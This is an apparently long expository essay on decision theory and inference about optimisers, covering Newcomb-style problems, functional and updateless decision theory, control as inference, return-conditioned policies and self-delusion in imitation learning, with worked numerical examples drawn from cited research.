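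The forecast is about a disposition. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that the forecast depends only on what the agent would do if it saw both boxes full. This keeps the problem consistent. Suppose an agent takes both boxes when it sees the million and one box when it doesn't. If the predictor had to forecast the act itself, this agent would prove every forecast wrong. But the predictor can correctly forecast that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the million, and leave the second box empty.

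Suppose the forecast is right 99% of the time. An agent that takes one box if the million is there, and both if it isn't, expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that always takes both expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. But an agent that uses the fixed-antecedent rule keeps the same credence that the million is there under either policy. If that credence is 1/2, it values the policies at $500,500 and $501,000, so it takes both boxes.

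This is a mistake about what to believe, regardless of which boxes one should take. Suppose an onlooker who can't see the boxes learns that the participant would take only one box on seeing the million. The onlooker should become 99% confident that the million is there. The fixed-antecedent rule would leave that confidence at 1/2, because it doesn't account for the link between the participant's disposition and the contents of the box.

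Garrabrant suggests a patch in *Conditioning on Conditionals* for predictors that work by running a copy of the agent. The agent can suppose that the copy and the original both take one box on seeing the million. The copy's choice then makes the million more likely to be there for the original. Garrabrant finds this unsatisfying because the agent has to know in advance where all its copies are. It is also unclear what the agent should do about a predictor that forecasts its behaviour without running a copy, for example by proving something about its code.

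### The disposition on a causal graph

MacDermott and colleagues represent the agent's disposition on a causal graph by giving its decision rule a node separate from the act. An arrow runs from the rule to the act. The rule also affects the prediction, which in turn affects the act because the agent sees what is in the boxes.

A CDT agent takes the contents of the boxes as given and intervenes on the act. An EDT agent conditions on both the contents and the act. Once either agent has seen the million, its act gives it no further evidence about the contents, so each takes both boxes. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, an agent chooses how its decision function will behave wherever it runs. MacDermott and colleagues model this as intervening on the rule without conditioning on what the agent sees. The intervention changes the prediction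 as well as the act, so an FDT agent takes one box. They say an updateless version of CDT would do the same.

In the discussion under *The Happy Dance Problem*, Demski suggests that updateless CDT would take both boxes. His conclusion differs from that of MacDermott and colleagues because the graphs differ. He was replying to someone who had proposed a two-node graph with an arrow from money to agent, where changing how the agent responds can't affect the money. MacDermott and colleagues include an arrow from the rule to the prediction, so the same change affects the probability that the box is full. The agent has to know something about the predictor to decide which graph is right, because examining its own decision theory won't settle it.

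An agent has to know what the predictor measures, not just how accurate it is. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) distinguishes predictors that measure possible causes of an agent's decision theory, such as age, sex and education, from predictors that also measure its possible effects, such as eye movements, body language and neural activity. If someone intervened to change the agent's decision theory, a predictor that measures the effects could change its forecast to match. A predictor that relies only on age would make the same forecast as before, which might now be wrong.

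We can build this into the Happy Dance problem. Suppose half of all agents are old, the money goes to all old agents and no young ones, and the code makes 80% of old agents and 20% of young ones dance. The four probabilities are still 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, as in the predictor model. An agent that doesn't know its age and conditions on its disposition expects $720 from dancing and $200 from not dancing. But rewriting its code to make it dance wouldn't change its age, so its chance of getting the money would still be 0.5. An agent that intervenes on its disposition therefore expects $450 from dancing and $500 from not dancing, so it doesn't dance.

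Under either method, an agent that knows its age has no reason to dance. If it is old, it gets the money whatever its code does, and if it is young, it gets nothing. For an agent that doesn't know its age, the disposition variable determines what it should believe when it learns "I would dance", but EDT and CDT still disagree about whether that is a reason to dance.

MacDermott and colleagues describe how to learn the relevant probabilities from data. For EDT, one need only watch similar agents and record what they see, do and receive. For CDT, one has to assign acts at random, from outside the system, so that the predictor can't foresee them. To measure the effect of a disposition, one would instead have to change the agents' rules before the predictor examined them, then see whether its forecasts changed.

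### Where the correlation comes from

Most agents have no such data. In the two models above, the correlation between the disposition and the money was part of the description. Demski thinks his disposition variable is almost as mysterious as writing down the probability of everything given every policy, unless there is an account of where beliefs about the variable come from.

Formal statements of updateless decision theory have the same gap. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) sets out two versions. In the later one, the agent considers every mapping f from inputs to outputs that it might be implementing. For each mapping, a "mathematical intuition" function M(f, E) gives the probability that, if the agent implemented f, the programs it cares about would run as E describes. The agent then chooses the mapping with the highest expected utility. M contains all the agent's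 beliefs about how predictors respond to its policy, and McAllister lists it among the things one must specify before the algorithm can run.

Wei Dai offered an answer in a comment on *The Happy Dance Problem*. He would write the disposition as the logical statement S('M') = 'H', which says that the agent's code, S, returns 'H' ("dance") when given 'M', the input that reports the money. On his account, the correlation exists because part of the predictor's computation analyses S, and the result of that analysis should be logically correlated with what S returns.

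Dai's earlier *Towards a New Decision Theory* makes this more concrete by treating the world as a program that calls S. The coin model is a program that tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, produces the money and runs S on 'M'. The predictor model is a program that analyses what S does on 'M', produces the money if the analysis forecasts a dance, and then runs S. To evaluate an output, the agent traces what would change in the program if S returned it. The output has no effect on whether the money appears in the coin program, but it may in the predictor program, by changing the forecast.

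This is the best available account of why the two models differ, and it also explains why records of money and dancing don't distinguish them. But an agent that knows the program must still judge how closely the predictor's analysis matches its own output, usually when it can't run either one to the end. Dai called this an open problem in 2009 and left it to the mathematical intuition. In his later comment he asked whether logical induction, a market-like method for assigning credences to uncomputed facts, now gives the right answer.

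Demski's *CDT=EDT=UDT* gives a reason to doubt that it does so automatically. In his example, an agent with credences from logical induction repeatedly faces transparent Newcomb. The predictor is perfect, and it fills the large box only if a simulation of the agent, shown a full box, takes only that box. The agent chooses the act with the higher expected utility, apart from occasional exploration.

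The agent therefore sees a full box only on rounds when it takes one box. It becomes almost certain that it takes one box whenever it sees a full box, even if its program would take both on nearly every round. Outside the simulation, it never takes both boxes after seeing a full box, so it never learns what happens when it does. Its beliefs about the result can be anything, and Demski shows that one trader with enough initial wealth in the market can make it choose either way. The agent learns the mathematical fact that its program takes both boxes on the input "full", but its decision procedure doesn't use this fact.

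Demski points out that the data the agent needs is available. It could run its own program on observations it didn't receive, and so learn its dispositions. It could also notice that the box was empty on the rounds when its program would have taken both boxes. If there were enough rounds and its disposition varied between them, it could then estimate the probability of a full box given each disposition. Demski couldn't turn the idea into a working algorithm. He later stopped endorsing the direction the essay argues for, though he stands by most of its specific observations. The idea also wouldn't help an agent that faces the problem only once and has no similar cases to learn from.

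### Does a function assume too much?

Some people object to the disposition variable itself. Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* examines a view she calls counterfactual nonrealism, on which there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. An agent that holds this view can still deliberate, because it doesn't yet know what it will do and can consider material conditionals about its options. Demski argued in reply that the Happy Dance problem shows why the agent shouldn't condition on the material conditional "not O, or A". He agreed that it could sensibly condition on A(obs) = act, where A is now the agent treated as a function and obs is an observation. But he thought this gave up nonrealism, because the function already specifies what the agent would do given other observations.

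Taylor first answered that the agent in the Happy Dance problem should already have updated on the money. "No money, or I dance" is then equivalent to "I dance", and the agent correctly prefers $1,000 to $900. Demski accepted that this avoids the problem, but noted that the choice of conditional matters only for an updateless agent. Updating first also causes a problem in transparent Newcomb, where an agent that has already conditioned on seeing the million will take both boxes.

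Taylor also denied that A(obs) = act is a counterfactual. Demski proposed testing whether a claim is a real counterfactual by asking if it can be true or false whether or not its condition holds. Suppose an agent has seen a coin land heads and considers whether it pays on tails. The material conditional "not tails, or I pay" is true whatever the agent would do on tails. The conditional probability P(pay | tails) is undefined, because tails has probability zero. But A(tails) = pay could still be true or false, so by this test it is a real counterfactual, a claim about what the agent would do in a case that didn't arise.

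Taylor replied that when the observation is a sensory input, A(tails) = pay is just a logical fact about a program. She agreed that Demski's worry makes sense when the observation is itself a logical fact, and he seems to have accepted the distinction. Taylor's point about programs looks right, because a sorting program has a definite output for a list that nobody has ever given it, and saying so doesn't require any theory of other possible worlds. It is harder to defend the same claim about a person, who may have no settled response to a situation they have never considered.

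The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a further difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory*. FDT asks an agent to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so on the usual way of reasoning about such suppositions, the box would be both full and empty if the function returned the other answer. It is also unclear what else the agent should hold fixed, such as the function's outputs on other problems.

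Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both boxes in transparent Newcomb, for the same reason that defenders of CDT give in the ordinary problem. He accepts that an engineer designing an agent could reasonably consider the benefits of being the kind of agent that predictors reward, although he doubts that FDT would always do better. His argument is about which act to choose, so it doesn't affect what the onlooker should believe about the boxes.

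He also suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This is an ordinary proposition that could be true or false, since some possible agents choose A and others don't. The two models of the Happy Dance problem fit this reading well, with the agent dividing its credence between being the kind that dances and the kind that doesn't. But the agent has to be unsure which kind it is. Once it works out that its code doesn't make it dance, it gives "I am the kind that dances" probability zero and can no longer condition on that proposition. Taylor himself prefers to have the agent suppose that its source code is different too.

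## What an optimiser's choice says about the world

An agent that knows how an optimiser responds to inputs can infer the input from the output. The output is evidence about the world, provided the optimiser knew something the agent didn't. If an optimiser has no information about where copper lies, its choice of where to dig is not evidence about the copper's location, however good the optimiser is.

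### The copper survey

Suppose copper lies either north or south of a camp, with probability 1/2 each. An optimiser that wants copper reads a survey that points to the correct side 90% of the time, and it digs where the survey points. An onlooker knows all this but hasn't seen the survey.

| Copper | Survey points | Credence at the start | After learning "it dug north" |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 0.45 | 0.9 |
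| North | South | 0.05 | 0 |
| South | North | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| South | South | 0.45 | 0 |

The output claim "it dug north" removes the two worlds where the survey points south, so the probability that the copper is in the north rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It can't rise further, because the choice carries no more information than the survey did. An onlooker who had already read the survey would learn nothing about the copper from the digging.

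The disposition claim "given a survey that points north, it would dig north" is true in all four worlds, so it rules out none of them and the probability stays at 0.5.

Suppose someone who knows the survey's result says, before any digging, "Given the real survey result, the optimiser would dig north." This claim also uses "would", but it is true only if the survey points north, so the onlooker should move to 0.9 straight away.

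So an optimiser's choice is evidence about the world only if its input came from the actual world, and you can't tell that from the mood of the verb. Even a plain past-tense report, such as "it chose north", can be worthless as evidence about the copper. If engineers tested the optimiser yesterday on a survey they had made up, the report may be true, but the probability that the copper is in the north stays at 0.5.

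What the speaker knows also matters, as it did with the conditional claims earlier. Someone who has read only the optimiser's program might say "whatever the survey's result, it would dig north" because the program digs north on either result. A sensible optimiser can behave like this. Suppose the copper is worth 10, and digging costs 1 in the north and 9.5 in the south. If the survey points south, digging there is worth 9 − 9.5 = −0.5 on average, and digging north is worth 1 − 1 = 0. The optimiser correctly digs north either way, so its choice is no evidence of what the survey found, because an output is evidence about an input only if some other input would have changed it.

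### Doubt about what the optimiser wants

Suppose that instead of being certain that the optimiser wants copper, the onlooker thinks there is a 20% chance that it wants to avoid copper, in which case it digs on the side the survey advises against. If the copper is in the north, the optimiser digs north with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the copper is in the south, it digs north with probability 0.26. Learning that it dug north therefore raises the probability of northern copper to only 0.74. At a 50% chance of avoidance, the choice would be no evidence of where the copper is, and above 50%, digging north would be evidence that the copper is in the south.

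The onlooker can then learn about the optimiser's goal from the result of the digging. The probability that the optimiser was avoiding copper falls from 0.2 to about 0.03 if it strikes copper, and rises to about 0.69 if the hole is empty. An onlooker who had read the survey could have worked out the goal as soon as the digging began.

In practice we are often unsure of the beliefs behind a choice too, and then even knowing everything an optimiser would do may not reveal its goal. An optimiser that wants copper and trusts the survey digs in exactly the same places as one that avoids copper and thinks the survey is usually wrong. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study the general problem by imagining a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every sequence of inputs and looks for a goal and beliefs that would make those responses optimal.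 They show that every system has at least one such description, though it may be trivial, and that there are usually many.

Their framework also shows how an onlooker can misread a system's beliefs. They treat a system as trying to succeed at least once, possibly without ever learning whether it has. Such a system acts as though it has not yet succeeded, because its actions matter only in that case. Suppose the optimiser can dig two holes and never learns what the first one contained. If the survey points north, it digs north first and south second. An onlooker who saw only the second hole, and who assumed that the optimiser digs where it expects copper, would assign a probability of 0.9 to copper being in the south, when the correct figure is 0.1.

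### Choosers that make mistakes

Most choosers sometimes pick an option that is worse by their own lights. A common model makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) = exp(βv(a)) / Σ exp(βv(b)).

Here v(a) is the value the chooser expects from option a, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the chooser picks the best one. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives a policy of this form for an agent that values both reward and randomness in its choices.

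To apply the formula to the survey, let copper be worth 1, and ignore the cost of digging and any doubt about the optimiser's goals. Digging where the survey points has an expected value of 0.9, and digging on the other side has an expected value of 0.1. At β = 1, the optimiser follows the survey with probability 0.69, and learning that it dug north raises the probability of northern copper to 0.65. At β = 5, it follows the survey with probability 0.98, and learning that it dug north raises the probability of northern copper to 0.89.

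The model assumes that worse mistakes are less likely, and that nothing else about the options matters. A chooser that reads its map upside down breaks this assumption, because it makes the worst mistake every time. The model is also sensitive to how the onlooker lists the options. If they count the northern site as two identical pits, the optimiser has two ways of digging north by accident, and at β = 1 the figure drops from 0.65 to 0.61. The onlooker also needs a value for β, and choices alone can't separate it from the scale of the values because, as Levine points out, one can always multiply such a constant into the reward.

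### Predicting choices in new circumstances

An onlooker can also try to infer an optimiser's dispositions from its past outputs, including what it would do on an input it has never received. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much past behaviour can reveal about this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

Their assumptions mostly favour the onlooker. The AI acts as if it had a causal model of its surroundings, and it chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to that model. They call the model grounded if it is correct about the effects of every decision in the environment where the onlooker watches the AI, and they assume that it is. The onlooker sees the utility the AI receives, and sees each decision often enough to learn its effects.

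In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Doctors are considering using the AI for patients who also take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original data, 40% of patients had that blood pressure without the drug. B worked for all of them and A worked for half. The drug changes nothing for these patients, so they still give B an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, as a share of all patients.

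The data don't show how the other 60% would respond at the new blood pressure, so the AI's model could predict anything from A working for all of them and B for none to the reverse. The overall advantage that the model gives B could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The range includes zero, so the onlooker can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the data equally well. With the second drug, one model predicts that B works for 80% of patients and A for 20%, while the other predicts that B works for 40% and A for 80%.

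They prove an exact condition for ruling out a decision when someone fixes a variable in this way. In the example, the condition is that the known advantage is bigger than the share of patients whose response is unknown. If 80% of patients had already had the right blood pressure, with the same response rates, B's advantage would be at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the onlooker could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose A.

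The AI's decision is harder to predict from its past behaviour when it knows less about what has changed. If it learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range of possible decisions, and so does knowing something about the causal structure.

Weakening the assumptions widens the range for B's advantage. If the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1, the range grows from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.55, 0.88]. The AI might also pursue a proxy for the measured outcome. If the proxy is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, the range is [−0.64, 0.82]. If the onlooker knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the outcome, the range is [−1, 1], which includes every possible value.

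These are worst-case bounds. An onlooker with credences about which causal model the AI uses can still assign a probability to the AI choosing B. But where the bounds include zero, that probability depends partly on those credences, and more data of the same kind won't correct them if they are wrong.

### Knowing that it will succeed but not how

An onlooker can sometimes predict what an optimiser will achieve without predicting what it will do. In Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The more intelligent we think a program is, the less sure we become of its exact actions and the more sure we become of their result.

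The copper example is a simple case of this. Before the optimiser reads the survey, the onlooker thinks it will dig north with probability 0.5 and find copper with probability 0.9. A more accurate survey would raise the probability of finding copper without changing the probability of digging north.

Chess moves can also be hard to predict because the player is stronger than the person predicting them. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* argues that anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict all of them, but may still predict some, such as an obvious recapture. Being hard to predict doesn't show that a program is good, since it may just search among options that people rarely consider.

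If you are confident of the result, each action is informative. A passenger who is sure that the friend will reach the airport and sees them turn left learns that the airport is probably reachable by going left. Someone who expected the friend to drive at random would learn nothing from the turn. In the copper example, learning only that the optimiser will find copper gives you no information about where the copper is, and learning only that it dug north gives you a probability of 0.9 that the copper is in the north. Learning both makes you certain that it is.

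An agent is in the same state of mind when it designs a successor or changes its own code. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that the agent must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe or do. It has to rely on general reasons to think the successor's choices will be good.

### Endorsing another agent's judgement

Abram Demski has proposed a definition of what it is to rely on another agent in this way, which he calls endorsement. One agent endorses another's beliefs about X if, on learning that the other's credence in X is p, it would adopt p as its own:

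P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p.

The quotation marks show that the first agent treats the other's credence as a fact about the world that it might learn. Suppose Alice and Bob are both unsure how a coin will land, and only Bob looks at it afterwards. Alice then endorses Bob's credence, even if she thinks he occasionally misreads coins, as long as his credence allows for that, but Bob has no reason to endorse hers. Demski thinks this asymmetry is important because an agent that could endorse only opinions identical to its own could never improve.

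He extends the idea to choices. Alice endorses Bob as pursuing a goal if she would copy whatever choice she learned he had made, were she pursuing that goal herself. The onlooker in the copper example endorses the optimiser as a seeker of copper, since they would dig north on learning that it dug north. They still would if there were a 20% chance that it avoids copper, because the probability of copper to the north would be 0.74, which is above one half. If the chance of avoidance were above 50%, they would endorse it as an avoider of copper instead. The onlooker can endorse the optimiser without predicting its choice, as long as they know what they would do on learning it.

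For Demski, this is also a test of whether Alice sees Bob as an agent. A reader objected that children are clearly agents, although adults do most things better. Demski replied that children often do count as agents under his definition, because they surprise him enough in pursuing their own goals. For cases where they don't count, he suggested judging them from the viewpoint of someone with less knowledge or less time to think.

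Advisers can't always be ranked consistently by whose advice one would still follow after hearing another's. Demski expected that they could but hadn't checked, and a reader found a counterexample. Someone has to guess a hidden coin toss. Adviser Y is right 3/4 of the time and adviser Z is right 99% of the time. Adviser X knows nothing about the coin but raises a flag whenever Z is wrong. One should follow Z over Y when they disagree, and follow Y whatever X does. But if X raises the flag, one should do the opposite of what Z advises. How much to trust an adviser therefore depends on what else one knows, even when the adviser is one's earlier self.

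### "Its future behaviour will be optimal"

An agent that endorses an optimiser expects it to choose well given what it knows. Conditioning on the claim "its future behaviour will be optimal" can also change the agent's beliefs about luck, even though the claim seems to express the same expectation.

This happens in control as inference, an approach to planning that Levine sets out in his tutorial. The planner supposes that things go well and infers which actions were probably taken. At each step, the model has a yes-or-no variable for whether the step was "optimal". The probability of "yes" is exp(r), where r is the reward at that step. (Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, though one can drop the restriction.) The planner then conditions on a "yes" at every step. For each trajectory, meaning a complete sequence of states and actions, this gives

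P(trajectory | optimal) ∝ P(trajectory) × exp(total reward).

If the result of every action is certain, the feasible trajectory with the highest reward comes out as the most probable, which is what a planner wants. Problems arise when results depend on chance.

Suppose an agent can choose between a gamble that yields 0 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, and a safe act that yields −3. The gamble's expected value is −9, so the safe act is much better. The agent starts with credence 1/2 in each act.

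| What happens | Reward | Credence at the start | Credence × exp(reward) | After conditioning on "optimal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and win | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6674 |
| Gamble and lose | −10 | 0.45 | 0.00002 | 0.0003 |
| Safe act | −3 | 0.5 | 0.0249 | 0.3323 |

After conditioning, the odds are two to one that the agent takes the gamble. Conditioning also raises the probability that the gamble wins if taken from 0.1 to 0.6674/0.6677, or about 0.9996. An agent that picked its act at those two-to-one odds would expect an average reward of about −1 but get about −7.

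Levine explains that the planner in effect assumes it has some control over chance as well as over its own actions. Conditioning on optimality changes the planner's beliefs about everything that affects the reward, and the outcome of the gamble affects the reward most. The formula for an action's value uses the logarithm of an average of exponentials instead of the ordinary average over outcomes, so one very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones.

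*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) gives the general form, (1/λ) log E[exp(λ × total reward)], where E is the average over outcomes and λ sets the attitude to risk. Under this formula, the gamble is worth its true average of −9 when λ is near zero and −2.3 when λ = 1, and it beats the safe act when λ is above about 0.77. But changing λ is the same as changing the units of reward, which shouldn't affect whether a bet is worth taking.

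The conditioning itself is valid. The numbers in the table would be correct if someone had watched the whole episode and was more likely to report "that went optimally" the higher the reward. The gamble would have won in nearly every case that led to that report. But someone who says that an optimiser's *future* behaviour will be optimal usually means that it will choose the act with the best average result. Conditioning on that makes the safe act certain and leaves the gamble's chance of winning at 0.1.

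### Holding chance fixed

Levine fixes this by letting the supposition change the policy but not the probabilities of what follows each action. He looks for the distribution over trajectories that is closest to the conditioned one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those that keep these probabilities at their true values. The solution maximises average reward plus a bonus for randomness. It gives each act a probability proportional to the exponential of its average value, as in the model of noisy choice. The safe act is about 403 times as likely as the gamble (e⁻³ to e⁻⁹), and the gamble still wins with probability 0.1.

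This rule keeps a claim about good choices from changing the odds, much as the fixed-antecedent rule kept a claim about the agent's response from changing the colour of the lamp. It has a similar limit, because holding the odds fixed ignores evidence if the optimiser has inside information about the gamble.

Suppose the optimiser receives a tip about whether the gamble will win, and the tip is right 99% of the time. After a favourable tip the gamble wins with probability 0.92, so the optimiser takes it. An onlooker who sees the optimiser gamble should raise the probability of a win from 0.1 to 0.92. If the tip were right only 90% of the time, the probability of a win after a favourable tip would be only 0.5. The gamble would average −5, so the optimiser would never take it. Before conditioning on good behaviour, the onlooker therefore has to decide which chance events the optimiser could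 know about, and hold the others fixed.

### Policies that imitate lucky runs

The same bias appears in machine learning. A return-conditioned policy is trained on records of past runs to predict each action from the situation and the total reward that followed, called the return. To use it, you specify a high return and take the action it predicts. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, from 2021.

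Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how imitating successful runs can fail. In their example, the data come from an agent that chooses each of three actions equally often. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another is a gamble that averages −2.5 but sometimes also gives 1. Among the runs with a reward of 1, a third came from the gamble and two thirds from the safe action. A policy that imitates those runs therefore averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the policy has already learned the correct conditional probabilities.

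They prove that such a policy can reliably achieve what one asks for only if conditioning on the request does not change the probabilities in the environment. Their method, ESPER, therefore sorts past runs into groups that carry no information about luck, and conditions on each group's average return. On their gambling task, where the best possible average is 1, ESPER scored 1.0 and ordinary return-conditioning scored −0.02. In the puzzle game 2048, where the maximum is also 1, ESPER scored 0.81 and return-conditioning scored 0.57.

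Researchers still consider this a current problem. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes "optimistic inference" as a known challenge for planning as inference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof that return-conditioning finds the best policy only under strong assumptions, including a nearly deterministic environment.

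*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives a more favourable result for policies that imitate the actions in successful runs, where each run either succeeds or fails. Such a policy can't re-create the luck in those runs, but Russo proves that, if the imitation is exact, it succeeds at least as often as the policy that produced them. The improvement can be very slow. If two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and are chosen equally often at first, one round of imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

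The apparent conflict between Russo's result and what happened in the gamble comes from their different definitions of success. For graded rewards, his guarantee holds if the probability of counting a run as a success rises linearly with its reward. The exponential instead gives a reward of −3 a probability of 0.05 and a reward of −10 a probability of 0.00005, so a moderate loss counts as almost complete failure. Here is how several definitions affect the choice between the gamble and the safe act.

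| What the agent conditions on | Probability of gambling | Belief that the gamble wins | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.1 | −6.0 |
| "Optimal", with probability exp(reward) | 0.67 | 0.9996 | −7.0 |
| Success, with probability (reward + 10)/10 | 0.125 | 1 | −3.75 |
| Reward of −3 or more | 0.09 | 1 | −3.5 |
| Reward above −3 | 1 | 1 | −9.0 |
| "Optimal", with chance held fixed | 0.002 | 0.1 | −3.0 |

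In every row where the agent conditions on a result without holding chance fixed, it becomes sure or nearly sure that the gamble would win. In two of those rows it still chooses better than before, so overconfidence about luck is a separate error from choosing badly. This error may never harm an agent that only imitates the resulting choices, but it will do great harm to one that uses the same beliefs to decide how much to stake on the gamble.

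The two rows with a cut-off show why raising it is risky. A cut-off of −3 works slightly better than the straight-line rule, but any higher cut-off selects the gamble every time. Russo finds the same pattern in a simulation with 99 volatile options that average 0.5 and one steady option that averages 0.9. Moderately high cut-offs favoured the steady option, but very high ones favoured options that occasionally produced very high values.

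*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) spreads credence over whole policies instead of conditioning on individual runs, and gives more weight to policies with a higher expected return. The weight on the policy "take the gamble" therefore depends on its losing runs as well as its winning ones. If the weight is the exponential of the expected return, the safe policy is again favoured by about 403 to 1, and the belief that the gamble wins one time in ten doesn't change.

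## Updating on actions one has already taken

An onlooker who sees an optimiser dig north should become more confident that there is copper in the north. What an agent should infer from its own digging is less obvious. It can condition on the act, as an onlooker would, and update its beliefs about whatever tends to cause such acts. Or it can treat the act as an intervention, which gives no evidence about what caused the act, and learn only from what happens next.

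### Mistaking one's own act for an expert's

The best argument for intervention comes from systems that learn to act by imitating someone who knows more than they do. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with the prize equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A system watches many episodes without finding out what the expert knew. It learns that the expert opens each box half the time, and that the prize is always in the box the expert opens.

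Now the system has to choose for itself. Its model gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it picks at random and gets box 1. It then conditions on this pick. In its model, box 1 is picked only when the prize is in box 1, so its credence that the prize is there goes from 0.5 to 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have become just as certain that the prize was in box 2. A random pick doesn't depend on where the prize is, so the credence should have stayed at 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion.

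Let θ be the prize's location, a the pick and o what the agent finds in the box. The two ways of updating are:

- Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Here do(a) means that something outside the model set the act to a. Conditioning on do(a) differs from conditioning on a only in leaving out the factor P(a | θ), the expert's probability of picking a when the prize is at θ. Without that factor, the credence stays at 0.5 until the agent opens the box.

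Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice between five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others pay 25%. The expert in the model picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that knew all this, but not which arm was best, played three runs of twenty rounds under each rule. When it treated its past acts as interventions, it ended up on the best arm in all three runs. When it conditioned on them, it settled on the best arm in one run and mostly played a bad arm in the other two.

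Six runs are not many, but the arithmetic shows why this happens. Under conditioning, choosing an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best one, compared with any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Getting nothing from it multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. So when an agent pulls an arm and gets nothing, its odds on that arm double. In one run, the imitator pulled arm 3 nineteen times and was paid only five times. These results alone made arm 1, which it had never tried, about 20,000 times as likely as arm 3 to be the best. But conditioning on the nineteen pulls multiplied the odds in favour of arm 3 by 6¹⁹, so the imitator ended up favouring arm 3 by about 30 billion to one.

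Intervening requires a causal model as well as probabilities. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, an agent that treated its pick as an intervention would rightly become certain of finding the prize.

### Repairs

Ortega and colleagues proposed counterfactual teaching, a way of training systems to avoid self-delusion. The system predicts the expert's next act and samples its own act from that prediction. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals what they would have done, and the training penalises the system for giving that act a low probability. The system's own act stays in the history, so the system learns what an expert would do after acts by someone who didn't know where the prize was.

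This requires an expert who is present to answer. Recordings alone aren't enough, because if the system acts differently from the recording, the rest of the recording no longer follows from what the system did. Switching to another recording that begins with the system's act doesn't help, since the prize may have been somewhere else in that episode. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem that more data wouldn't solve, but they pointed out that the delusion matters little when observations quickly reveal the hidden facts.

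Later researchers found the same mistake in other settings. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) describes a "latching" effect, in which a learner takes a random first action, treats it as the expert's, and keeps repeating it. The paper attributes this to methods that assume the expert produced the whole history, an assumption that methods trained on the learner's own histories don't make.

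*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) offers a way to use recordings. The imitator first explores and learns to infer the hidden variable from what happens. It then applies this inference to the recordings of the expert during training, and to its own situation when it acts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that further training on the correct distribution removes the delusion, and that little of it is needed because the system has already learned the structure of the task, such as the rules of a game. It measures the delusion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an informed policy's actions and the uninformed model's predictions, which is 1 bit for the two boxes.

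An imitator can make a related mistake without its own acts being involved. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses a driver who brakes for a hazard. Braking also turns on the brake light on the dashboard, so an imitator that sees the dashboard may learn to brake whenever the light is on. As with the boxes, a hidden cause (here, the hazard) explains both what the expert did and what the imitator saw.

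### Conditioning on who acted

A defender of conditioning can reply that the system with the two boxes conditioned on the wrong claim. It had learned that it picked box 1 itself, without knowing where the prize was, but it updated as if an expert had picked the box.

| Prize | Pick | Credence if an expert picks | After learning that the expert picked box 1 | Credence if the agent picks at random | After learning "I picked box 1" |
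|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | Box 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Box 1 | Box 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Box 2 | Box 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Box 2 | Box 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Both updates in the table are ordinary conditioning, and the second leaves the prize at even odds. Everitt and colleagues suggest, on behalf of EDT, that an agent should learn about a hidden state from its act if the act is more likely in some states than in others. A random pick is equally likely wherever the prize is, so the agent learns nothing from it about where the prize is.

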